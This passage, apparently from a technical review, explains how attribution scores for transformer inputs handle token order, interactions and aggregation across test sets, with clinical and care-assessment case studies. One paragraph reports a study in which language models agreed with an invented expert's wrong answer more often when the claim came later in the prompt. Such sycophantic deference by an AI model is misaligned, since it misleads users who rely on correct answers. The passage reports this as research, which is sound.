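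The difficulty is knowing which pairs to test. A 200-token note contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

### Why order has no score of its own

A cough recorded before a patient is prescribed an ACE inhibitor (a blood-pressure drug) may come from an infection, while one recorded afterward may be a side effect of the drug. The two patients' histories can contain the same codes in a different order.

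When an analyst applies layer integrated gradients to BERT's word-embedding table, the position vectors that represent order stay the same along the path, so they receive no score.

Attributing to the full embedding layer rarely solves this. With a PAD baseline, the baseline and the input have the same position vectors, which largely cancel when the method takes the difference. With a baseline of zeros, the position vectors change along the path, but summing a token's row merges the effects of its position and the word. Even a separate score for each position would miss order, because it would describe a single place in the text and order is a relation between two places.

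Order can still change the scores that the tokens receive. Let d and c be 1 if the drug and the cough are present, and suppose the model's output for "side effect" is s × d × c. Here s is 1 if the drug comes first and −1 if the cough comes first. Since s depends only on the positions, it stays fixed along the path:

| History | Output | Score for drug | Score for cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, then cough | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
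| Cough, then drug | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

A doctor who sees only the first history finds both codes highlighted, but a model that ignored order and computed d × c would produce the same heatmap. For the same reason, a method could get a perfect score on the ordered-pair shortcut of Bastings and colleagues by ranking both planted tokens at the top, without showing that their order determined the label.

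Swapping the two codes and rerunning the model would show whether their order affects its prediction. This test works well for patient histories, where almost any order of codes is possible, but less well for sentences, because swapping two words often produces nonsense.

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) moved whole passages, so the prompts still made sense. They gave multiple-choice questions to five language models with 8 billion parameters each. Every prompt also contained a short biography of an invented expert and the expert's claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. When the claim came later in the prompt, all five models agreed with the expert more often, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 50% to 60%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the earlier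 position was before or after the question, but both versions contained the same sentences, so the change must come from their order.

Position can also affect scores in ways that have little to do with meaning. In the same experiments, the first token of the prompt received the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with randomly chosen opening sentences. Before reading meaning into a highlighted first word, an expert should ask whether a different first word would have scored just as high.

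### Adding up the scores in a passage

One simple way to deal with groups is to define them in advance and add up the scores within each. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether their models based an answer on the expert or on the question, so they defined an Authority Share Index (ASI):

ASI = A / (A + Q)

A is the sum of the positive scores in the expert's biography and claim, and Q is the sum of the positive scores in the question and its answer options. An index of 0.5 means the two sums are equal. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the index was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it gave the correct answer, and 24 of these differences were statistically significant.

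The index is easy to interpret because each group has a clear meaning and the researchers chose the groups before seeing the scores. But it leaves out negative scores, which made up about half of the 2.44 million token scores in the study. If the expert's passage has scores of 4 and −4 and the question has a single score of 2, the index is 4/6, or 0.67, even though the passage's scores add up to 0. A longer passage also tends to have more small positive scores.

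The method also partly produces the difference between the two kinds of response. Nguyen and colleagues computed attributions for the logit of whichever answer the model chose. If the model agreed with the expert, that answer was the letter named in the claim, so the claim naturally supported it. If the model chose another letter, the claim would tend to receive negative scores, which the index drops. Deleting the claim and recording how often the answer changes would test its influence more directly.

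Even a sum of token scores that includes the negative ones usually differs from the effect of removing the passage. Suppose x1 and x2 are in different sentences. Removing the first sentence lowers the output by 1 if the model needs both tokens, by 1/2 if each token adds half, and by 0 if either token is enough, but the sentence's scores sum to 1/2 in all three cases.

If both tokens are in the same sentence, the sentence's total is 1 in all three cases, and removing the sentence lowers the output by 1 each time. Summing therefore correctly handles interactions within a sentence but splits the credit for interactions between sentences. The sum is guaranteed to equal the effect of removing the sentence if the sentence does not interact with the rest of the text and the removal uses the same baseline as the scores.

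In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of scoring sentences. One adds up the token scores from integrated gradients or SHAP. The other masks whole sentences, which measures their effects more directly but works only with SHAP. To test whether the results were stable, they trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the top-scoring 25% of sentences or tokens for the same text.

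On film reviews, whole-sentence SHAP gave the two BERT models identical top sentences in 53% of reviews, but their top tokens were never identical. Sentences were more stable than tokens for all four models tested on two of the three datasets, but for none of them on the third, which consisted of Wikipedia articles.

The researchers also compared a trained model with one whose upper layers had random weights. A good explanation should differ between the two. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for top tokens. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sets of two or three sentences often have no overlap by chance. For example, two random picks of two sentences from the same eight have none in common 54% of the time. For summed integrated gradients scores, sentences did worse than tokens on this test, though they were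 usually more stable between the two trained models.

Whole sentences are easier to read than scattered words, but an expert is less likely to object to them. If a highlighted sentence mentions chest pain, a troponin result and the name of the ward, a cardiologist will probably approve of it, even if the model used only the ward name. Zafar and colleagues had crowdworkers label texts with no highlights, highlighted sentences or highlighted tokens. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% with sentences and 80% with tokens. On Wikipedia articles, where the task was to spot promotional writing, accuracy was 62% without highlights, 65% with sentences and 61% with tokens. The differences between sentences and tokens were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The crowdworkers were also asked to find the right label, not to judge what the model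 had used.

### Scoring pairs with Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues proposed a way to score every pair without choosing groups in advance. A token's integrated gradients score is itself a number that depends on the whole input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, therefore applies integrated gradients a second time to find out how much token j contributes to the score of token i:

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ [∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ∂x_j] dα dβ

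The second derivative in the square brackets measures how quickly the slope for i changes as j changes. It is zero everywhere if the model adds up the effects of i and j. The interaction score is the same in both directions, so a pair's total interaction is Γ_ij + Γ_ji = 2Γ_ij. Subtracting all of a token's interactions from its integrated gradients score leaves its main effect. The main effects and interactions together add up to F(x) − F(x′), as ordinary scores do.

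If the model needs both tokens, the second derivative of x1 × x2 is 1 and the average of αβ is 1/4, so Γ_12 is 1/4. The pair's total is 1/2, and each token's main effect is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The table compares results like these with results from four runs of the model, listing the first token, the second token and the pair in that order.

| Rule | Integrated Hessians | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
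| Each adds half | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Either is enough | 3/4, 3/4, −1/2 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Exactly one | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1, 1, −2 |
| "No", "pain" | −1/4, 3/4, −1/2 | 0, 1, −1 |

Integrated Hessians distinguish all the rules and give every interaction the correct sign. But in these examples they assign only half of each interaction to the pair and split the rest between the two tokens. In "no pain", "no" therefore gets a main effect of −1/4, although it has no effect on the output without "pain". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that when a function consists purely of an interaction between two features, a method should assign nothing to either feature alone.

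Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is a fair description of the choice of how to divide a joint effect. But a pharmacist who reads that a drug has a main effect of 1/4 will think the drug raises the predicted risk when given alone, and running the model can show that it doesn't.

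The method also needs a network with nonzero second derivatives. Networks built from ReLUs are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. Standard BERT doesn't need this step because its activation function is already smooth.

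The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle for text. With 768 numbers per token, the interaction between two tokens is a sum of 768 × 768 = 589,824 terms. Software can compute one token's interactions with all the others in a single extra backward pass, so a 200-token note needs 200 of these passes at every point on the path. With 50 points, that is 10,000 extra passes, compared with 50 backward passes for ordinary integrated gradients.

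Janizek and colleagues timed their method, Integrated Hessians, and its alternatives on 1,000 inputs to a small network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with 5 features, but it scaled better than most of them. The researchers estimated that even a rough calculation of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours with 500 features. On simulated data with known interactions, Integrated Hessians found the strongest ones faster than most other methods. The tests on simulated data used ten features or fewer, while a clinical note has hundreds of tokens.

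The evidence on text consists of examples. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence and mostly had negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In "painfully funny", DistilBERT's score for "painfully" was negative, but the interaction between "painfully" and "funny" was positive.

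A reader can check such pairs at a glance, but others are confusing. When a review used several negative adjectives for the same film, the adjectives had positive interactions with one another. The positive sign only means that a fourth negative adjective adds less than the first, but a film critic who doesn't know the method might take it for a mistake.

Pairs are easiest to check when the field already studies them. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The most important feature was the presence of venetoclax, but its score varied widely from sample to sample. Using Integrated Hessians, they traced part of this variation to the other drug and found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. They then found the same interaction in separate laboratory data.

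That comparison gives good reason to believe the interaction is real, which a single score for venetoclax could not do. However, Janizek and colleagues warn that interactions in a model may not exist in the world, since the model may have learned from confounded data.

### From pairs of tokens to pairs of phrases

A pair of tokens often makes little sense without the words around it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from the University of Copenhagen, shows this with a fact-checking example. The model must compare a claim with a piece of evidence about the Rodney King riots, and the three kinds of explanation could highlight the following:

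- **Single tokens:** "Rodney", "California" and "USA".
- **Token pairs:** "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, and "USA" with "California".
- **Phrase pairs:** "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

To find pairs of phrases, which the thesis calls span interactions, a program scores the interactions between tokens and treats them as links in a network. It then applies Louvain community detection, a standard algorithm for clustering networks, and turns the clusters into pairs of phrases from different parts of the input.

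The phrase pair is the easiest of the three for an expert to judge. A geographer can say whether Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA, whereas "USA" and "California" could be linked for many reasons. Phrase pairs did best on most quality measures in the thesis's comparison, but they involved a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, the deletion measure of faithfulness.

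This trade-off matters because a phrase can contain words that the model hardly used. The clustering step may join "most populous" to "county" because the words belong together, which makes the result look more sensible than the model's behaviour. An analyst can test a phrase pair with the same four runs as a token pair, masking the first phrase, the second, both and neither. An interaction close to zero means that the model did not make the comparison the expert approved.

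### Searching for larger groups

Some predictions depend on three or more tokens, and testing every group soon becomes impractical. A 100-token text has about 79 million groups of up to five tokens. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can search for groups among about 1,000 tokens, on the assumption that only a few groups have a large effect.

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, masks many different subsets of the tokens, records the model's output each time and fits the formula

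f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m records which tokens are masked, k is a group of tokens, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of masked tokens in that group. For each group, the formula adds the coefficient F(k) if ⟨m,k⟩ is even and subtracts it if ⟨m,k⟩ is odd. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off.

The search works as follows:

1. Choose the masks so that the coefficients of all possible groups collapse into 256 sums. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
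2. Repeat the runs with the masks of certain tokens flipped. This reverses a coefficient's sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped tokens, so the pattern of signs identifies the group.
3. Read the pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used in data transmission, which can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. Remove the coefficients already found from the other sums and try to decode those again, until nothing changes.

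With the paper's settings, SPEX runs the model nearly 30,000 times for a 200-token note. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on models whose weights are secret, as long as the user can see the output scores.

Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative. On longer texts, SPEX's formula predicted the model's output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-word methods. Like a deletion test, this comparison relies on heavily masked text.

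Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In film reviews and image captions, dropping one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients left a group that also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore trains a set of decision trees, which are good at learning this kind of structure, to predict the model's output from the mask, then calculates the coefficients from the trees. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a linear model with one weight per feature.

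The small rules from the beginning of this section show when the shortcut works. If the model needs both tokens, the coefficients for the empty group, each token and the pair are all 1/4, so every smaller group within the pair has a nonzero coefficient. If it needs exactly one, the coefficients are 1/2 for the empty group, 0 for each token and −1/2 for the pair, so a method that relies on pairs coming with their members could miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly when interactions lack this structure.

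The example with four coefficients of 1/4 also shows why the raw output should be converted before an expert sees it. A pharmacist would call "both drugs needed" one joint effect, but the formula spreads it over four terms. Both papers explain how to convert the coefficients into other measures, including the effects that the four runs give.

Even after conversion, readers have a lot to go through. ProxySPEX keeps about 200 coefficients to describe one film review or captioned image accurately. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are "more difficult to parse than marginal alternatives" (single-feature scores), and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow.

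A short list of the strongest groups can still be useful. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" strongly negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. A reader can test this by replacing "trolley" with "train" and "lever" with "switch" and checking whether the error rate falls.

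SPEX also did well at finding sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. However, the measure counts how many sentences in each group people had marked, so it doesn't test whether the model combined those sentences correctly.

None of these methods captures order. Integrated Hessians keep the position vectors fixed when applied to word embeddings, and SPEX leaves every unmasked token where it was. In the example of the drug and the cough, both would report an interaction between the two codes, as they would for a model that ignored which code came first.

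### Reviewing interactions blind

Experts are good at thinking of reasons why two things might be connected, so they are even more likely to approve a list of interactions than a list of tokens. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend hiding from reviewers which results the method ranked highest, mixing in negative controls, and presenting results in a form the field already uses. Yu co-authored both SPEX papers, neither of which includes a blind review by experts.

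Their model case is a study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. It used iterative random forests, which repeatedly train sets of decision trees and keep combinations of features that consistently appear together in them. The method produced a ranked list of genes and gene pairs from more than a billion candidates. Cardiovascular biologists then reviewed interactions from the top and middle of the list, along with some chosen at random, without knowing which was which.

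The controls matter because the biologists' approval of top-ranked pairs is not evidence for the method if they find random pairs just as convincing. An analyst could set up the same kind of review for a transformer by giving a pharmacist 30 drug pairs, ten each from the top of the ranking, the middle and a random draw. The analyst would also record the model's output for each pair with both drugs, with each alone and with neither. The pharmacist's ratings would show which pairs make medical sense, and the four outputs would show which pairs affect the model's output by more than the sum of the two drugs' separate effects.

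## How scores are combined over a test set

The pharmacist's list of drug pairs would have to come from many patient records, and most published lists of top tokens also draw on many examples. Reading ten thousand heatmaps is impractical, so researchers combine each token's scores over a test set into one number and sort the tokens by it. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* describes the aim as finding the words with the most impact, which can show what a model learned and which altered inputs would expose its weaknesses. Researchers can combine the scores in several ways, which can put very different tokens at the top.

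### Same scores, different rankings

In an imaginary test set, token X appears twice, with scores of 0.8 and −0.8. Token Y appears once, with a score of 0.9. Token Z appears a thousand times, with a score of 0.05 each time.

| Summary | Calculation | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add up the scores | 0 | 0.9 | 50 | Z, Y, X |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of appearances | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Y, Z, X |
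| Mean absolute value | Drop the minus signs, then take the mean | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Y, X, Z |
| Median | Take the middle score, or the midpoint of the middle two | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Y, Z, X |
| Range | Subtract the lowest score from the highest | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | X, then Y and Z tied |

Z ranks first by sum because it is common, although it never changed a prediction by more than 0.05. Y ranks first by mean, based on a single text. X changed two predictions by large amounts in opposite directions, but its mean is 0, the same as that of a token with no effect on any prediction.

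A laboratory test's positive and negative scores can cancel out when averaged, because a high result may raise the predicted risk and a low one may reduce it. Du and colleagues therefore split each test in their asthma study into three tokens, for low, moderate and high results, before averaging. They also fitted a straight line to each test's scores across the ten percentile bands and ranked the tests by how steep the line was. This ranking would miss a test such as potassium if the model treated very high and very low results as equally dangerous, but the three averages would show the effect.

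The analyst can also make a word's scores cancel out by accident. Suppose "randomized" always raises the logit for "rigorous" by 0.8 relative to the logit for "not rigorous", and the program computes scores for whichever class the model predicts. The word then scores 0.8 in abstracts the model classifies as rigorous and −0.8 in those it classifies as not rigorous. Its mean score can be 0 even though it had the same effect every time. The analyst can avoid this by computing scores for the same class in every abstract.

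The mean absolute value keeps X visible but loses the direction of its effects. It can also give noisy tokens high scores. A token whose scores flip randomly between 0.1 and −0.1 gets 0.1, twice as much as Z, whose scores always have the same sign. Reporting the positive and negative averages separately, with a count for each, solves both problems.

The mean absolute value is nevertheless the default in common software, as Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Summarize with Caution*. All ten developers in their preliminary interviews used rankings of this kind. The default comes from tabular data, where every row has a value for every feature. Most tokens are missing from most texts, so the analyst has to decide whether to divide a token's sum by the number of times it appears or by the number of texts. Dividing by the number of texts produces the same ranking as the sum, and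 in a test set of 1,000 texts it would lower Y's score from 0.9 to 0.0009.

A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few extreme scores, but it also hides X. Du and colleagues plot the median with the interval that contains the middle 68% of a token's scores and the number of times the token appears, which would reveal X if it appeared many times. The median can also combine scores from several models. *Characterizing highly conserved fragments in 3′UTRs via statistical and transfer learning approaches* averages each DNA token's scores within each of ten models, then ranks the tokens by their median across the models, so one odd training run has little influence.

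### Why rare tokens rise to the top

A token's average score can be extreme by luck if the token appears only a few times. Suppose the score is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each appearance. A token that appears once has a 50% chance of averaging 1, compared with about 0.1% for a token that appears ten times. Most vocabularies contain many rare tokens, so some of them will reach the top of a list sorted by mean score.

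The 200 medical abstracts in the study by Zhou and colleagues contained 6,369 different tokens, but only 1,073 appeared at least ten times and only 87 at least a hundred times. With no minimum count, the top tokens for integrated gradients and SHAP included years and topic words as well as terms for study design. With a minimum count of 10 or 100, words such as "cohort", "randomly" and "blind" stood out.

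Many researchers set such a minimum. *Ensemble of deep learning language models*, which sorts papers about COVID-19, merges forms such as "simulation" and "simulations" and then drops words with fewer than five appearances. Du and colleagues use a gradual penalty:

adjusted score = mean score × max(0, 1 − k/n)

Here n is the number of appearances and k is a minimum the user chooses. With k = 30, a token that appears 30 times or fewer gets 0, one that appears 40 times keeps a quarter of its mean, and one that appears 3,000 times keeps 99%. This helps prevent tokens just above the minimum from dominating the list. However, the penalty doesn't account for how consistent the scores are, so a rare token with the same score every time is penalized as much as an equally rare token with erratic scores. Zhou and colleagues show a 95% confidence interval around each mean, which does reflect consistency.

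Other filters can remove words that matter. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy* discards words of one or two letters as trivial, including "no", which can reverse the meaning of a finding in a radiology report.

The study then keeps only the 15 highest-scoring words in each report and divides each word's total score by its count. If the count covers only the reports where the word made the top 15, the average is misleading. For example, a word that scores 0.9 in one report and 0.01 in 99 others, where it misses the top 15, would get an average of 0.9, although its average over all 100 reports is about 0.02.

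### Counting how often a token ranks high

Another approach is to count how often a token's score is among the highest in its text, ignoring the size of the scores. Okeson and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73 compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours, because a few people with large capital gains raised the average. Capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

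The range of the scores helped find such people. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme values in the data. Measuring the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead reduces the influence of outliers and picks out features that matter for a sizeable group.

Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers the usual ranking and then all four rankings. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. The researchers considered this an improvement because the single ranking had made people overconfident. After seeing the top-three ranking for a model trained on health data, another developer examined diastolic blood pressure more closely and found patients with values below 20, which are almost certainly data errors.

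For text, *A Multimodal Transformer* (2022) takes the ten highest-scoring words from every clinical note and counts how often each word appears in this pool. The count favours common words because it isn't divided by how often the word occurs overall. The study also sorts its highest-scoring tokens into clinically meaningful indicators, unclear tokens, and headers or common words, and prints all three columns. A doctor who saw only the meaningful indicators would see a list already selected for plausibility.

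Counting how often a token has one of the top three scores in a text favors tokens that appear in short texts. If scores were random, a token would be in the top three 20% of the time in a text of 15 tokens and 1% of the time in a text of 300. Using the top 10% of each text instead makes this probability about 10% at any length.

### Weighting by homogeneity

A model with several classes or tasks raises another problem, because a common word can collect small scores for all of them. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed giving more weight to words whose scores are concentrated in one class. A later German study of care assessments, described below, adapted the method to compare tasks. In that version, S_tj is the sum of phrase j's positive scores for task t, and the calculation has three steps:

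1. Find each task's share of the phrase's total: p_tj = S_tj / Σ_t S_tj
2. Compute the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread: H_j = −Σ_t p_tj log p_tj
3. Weight the sum: I_tj = [1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × S_tj

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any phrase. A phrase with all its scores in one task has an entropy of 0, and one with equal scores in every task has the highest possible entropy.

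Suppose there are two tasks, memory and self-care, and a phrase's positive scores add up to 30 for memory and 10 for self-care. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56. If the other phrases' entropies range from 0 to 0.69 (an even split), the weight is 1 − 0.56/0.69 ≈ 0.19, and the phrase's importance for memory falls from 30 to about 5.7. A phrase with only 10 points, all for memory, now ranks higher because its importance stays at 10.

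This removes words such as "the", but it also penalises phrases that matter for several tasks. The phrase with the most even spread always gets 0, however strongly the model relies on it. Because the formula weights a sum, it still favours frequent phrases over rare ones.

Van der Linden and colleagues combined LIME scores into overall word rankings in different ways, and tested each ranking by deleting words from every text in that order. Ranking by the square root of summed absolute scores, the method LIME's inventors had proposed for text, did only slightly better than random. The square root doesn't change the order, so ranking by the sum itself would give the same result. The mean absolute score and homogeneity weighting both did much better. The mean was slightly ahead on review sentences with two classes, and homogeneity weighting was ahead on newsgroup posts with twenty classes.

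### Whether scores from different texts are comparable

All these summaries treat a score of 0.5 in one text as equal to a score of 0.5 in another, even if one text is much longer. Because of completeness, the scores in a text add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and its output for the baseline. If that difference is 4 points and the tokens share it equally, each token gets 0.2 in a text of 20 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 400. Tokens that occur mostly in short texts therefore tend to have higher averages. Van der Linden and colleagues give a similar warning about LIME, whose scores also depend on the number of features and the size of the prediction.

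Token scores remain hard to compare across texts even if each text's scores are normalised before averaging. If all tokens in a text have equal scores, dividing by the L2 norm gives each token 0.2 in a text of 25 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 400. Normalisation also gives a text whose prediction barely moved about as much influence on the average as one whose prediction moved a lot. For example, if "troponin" scores 3 in a note with a norm of 10, and "ward" scores 0.5 in a note with a norm of 0.6, their normalised scores are 0.30 and 0.83, although the raw score for "troponin" is six times as high.

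Normalised scores can help identify which tokens usually score highest within their own text. Raw scores, listed separately for short and long texts, are better for finding which tokens change the output most.

Some researchers include only correct predictions because they expect explanations of mistakes to add noise. When Zhou and colleagues restricted their analysis to the 141 abstracts the model had classified correctly, the top tokens hardly changed. But excluding mistakes can hide the cues a developer needs to find. If a ward's name raises the predicted risk in 50 notes and the prediction is wrong in 45 of them, only five notes remain. A rule that tokens must appear at least ten times would then remove the name from the list.

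Averaging over more texts doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the baseline of PAD tokens had an 11.7% predicted probability of being rigorous, so every text started close to a prediction of "not rigorous". They warn that this may have inflated the scores of words that support "rigorous". Age, sex and other demographic tokens always come first in a patient's record. Du and colleagues worried that a baseline of zeros could make these tokens look too important, so they replaced each token with the average embedding for its category.

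### Care assessments in Germany

*Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of ways to combine attribution scores. When someone in Germany applies for long-term care benefits, an assessor writes notes and scores the person's independence in six areas of daily life, including mobility, cognitive skills and self-care. A weighted total of the six scores determines the level of care. The researchers wanted to learn from the notes which circumstances lead to which scores, and hoped to use this to improve the lists of criteria that the assessment service had drawn up by hand.

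The researchers obtained 72,680 applications submitted in Berlin and Brandenburg between 2017 and 2019, and used 50,876 of them to train a German clinical BERT model. The model predicted seven outcomes from the notes, one for each area and one for the overall need for care, each simplified to three levels. The notes averaged about 1,500 tokens, but BERT accepts only 512, so the researchers split them into overlapping segments and combined the results. The model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, was 80.8, compared with 76.1 for a linear model based on counts of words and short phrases.

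The researchers computed layer integrated gradients and relevance propagation scores for the BERT model, and turned them into ranked phrases as follows:

1. Add up the scores of each word's pieces.
2. Form phrases of one to three words, leaving out very common words, and average the scores of the words in each phrase.
3. Discard negative scores, because evidence against one outcome might be evidence for another.
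4. Combine each phrase's remaining scores over the dataset, either by taking the mean or by homogeneity weighting.

Discarding negative scores limits the mean to appearances with a positive score, so X from the first example would get 0.8. A phrase with a score of 0.8 in one application and −0.1 in 999 others would also get 0.8.

When phrases were ranked by their mean score, nearly all the top ones appeared only once. For cognitive skills, the top five from integrated gradients included "panic attacks" and "memory disorders drive deficit", each of which appeared once. With homogeneity weighting, the top five included "patchy" (6,442 appearances) and "short-term memory patchy" (3,974). Setting a minimum number of appearances didn't help, because the top phrases then had exactly that minimum. This would be expected if they ranked high by luck, since averages vary most for phrases with the fewest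 appearances. Şerbetci and colleagues add that many of the phrases that appeared once were unusual descriptions of common problems.

One author then rated the top 20 phrases for each of the seven outcomes, 140 per method, as correctly assigned to the outcome, assigned to the wrong one, or irrelevant. The last column of the table shows how often the top phrases appeared on average.

| Method | Correct | Wrong outcome | Irrelevant | Appearances |
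|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, homogeneity | 87% | 1% | 13% | 3,383 |
| Relevance propagation, homogeneity | 86% | 0% | 14% | 6,067 |
| Relevance propagation, mean | 83% | 9% | 8% | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 83% | 13% | 4% | 1 |
| Linear model, best version | 75% | 2% | 24% | 6,429 |

In deletion tests on individual texts, removing the words that relevance propagation scored highest damaged the predictions most, and integrated gradients came a distant second. The researchers then removed words from 500 test applications in the order of the overall lists. The list from integrated gradients with homogeneity weighting had the best ratings, but it did only about as well as a random order.

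The ratings measure plausibility, and the deletion test measures faithfulness. Homogeneity weighting selects phrases that point to one outcome, which is close to what the rater was checking. That probably explains why the weighting reduced wrong assignments for integrated gradients from 13% to 1%, while the share of irrelevant phrases rose from 4% to 13%.

The weighting may also have made the list do worse in the deletion test, which measured the effect on the prediction of overall care need. A phrase that matters for self-care should matter for the overall level too, and the formula gives lower scores to phrases that matter for both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because relevance propagation did slightly better with homogeneity weighting than with the mean. Redundancy may also have contributed, since deleting "patchy" from a long set of notes can leave several other descriptions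 of the same memory problem.

A near-random result means that the 87% is no evidence that the model used the listed phrases, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored them.

One rater's judgments are weak evidence even of plausibility. The gap between 87% and 83% is about six phrases out of 140, which could easily be chance, and many of the phrases are variants of one another. The rater had an interest in the outcome, and the paper doesn't mention a second rater or any attempt to hide which method produced each phrase. However, the rater didn't approve everything, since the versions of the linear model got only 58% to 75%. Independent care professionals could measure more reliably how sensible the lists are by rating the same phrases mixed with random ones from the notes.

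Adding raters still couldn't show what the model relied on. An analyst could test that by changing "short-term memory patchy" to "short-term memory intact" and rerunning the model.

The uncertainty matters less for finding new criteria than for concluding that there are none, because researchers can check a suggested phrase against the assessors' actual scores without using the model. Şerbetci and colleagues looked for phrases that were important for overall care need but not covered by any of the six areas, which would point to a gap in the questionnaire. They found none, but this is weak evidence that no gap exists, because the list may not reflect the model's behaviour.

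The researchers also made separate lists for applications where the model predicted a higher need for care than the assessor did. For one such error in the overall level, the top five phrases included "home respirator", which appeared three times, and "not", which appeared 1,886 times. "Not" means little without the words around it, and they suggest showing each phrase in its original context.

### Risk factors for pancreatic cancer

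In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025) used the share of appearances in the top 10%. They trained a transformer on diagnosis and medication records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, covering 15.9 million patients and 19,426 cases of pancreatic cancer. To keep the model from relying on obvious late symptoms, they removed the last three months of records before each cancer diagnosis. For predictions over three years, the ROC-AUC was 0.822 with both kinds of record, 0.789 with diagnoses alone and 0.763 with medications alone.

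For each code, Zheng and colleagues counted how often it was among the 10% of codes with the highest integrated gradients scores in a patient's history, and divided this by how often the code occurred. A code that occurs 400 times and is in the top 10% for 100 of those occurrences would get 25%. This prevents a code from ranking high just because it is common. But a code that occurs once and makes the top 10% would get 100%, so this measure needs a minimum count as much as the mean does. Zheng and colleagues do not mention one, although they did group the diagnoses into broad categories, which leaves fewer rare codes.

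They applied the measure to the 1,000 histories in the training data with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest. The leading diagnoses for high-risk patients were high blood pressure, diabetes, disorders of fat metabolism, acute pancreatitis, and chronic heart disease. The leading drugs were lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide (both for blood pressure), simvastatin (for cholesterol), aspirin, and metformin (for diabetes).

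Zheng and colleagues chose extreme cases partly because they expected the scores for confident, correct predictions to look reasonable. A list made this way will probably look more sensible than one made from all patients, and it gives little information about patients near the screening threshold, for whom a doctor might most want an explanation.

The list is a good source of hypotheses about which common codes affect the model's predictions for high-risk patients, and an analyst could test these hypotheses by deleting the codes.

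The combined ranking doesn't explain any one patient's prediction. High blood pressure ranks first, but some high-risk patients won't have it, and for others acute pancreatitis may matter far more. Okeson and colleagues call this kind of inference from a group to an individual an ecological fallacy. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a particular patient needs that patient's own scores and a few reruns of the model with codes removed.

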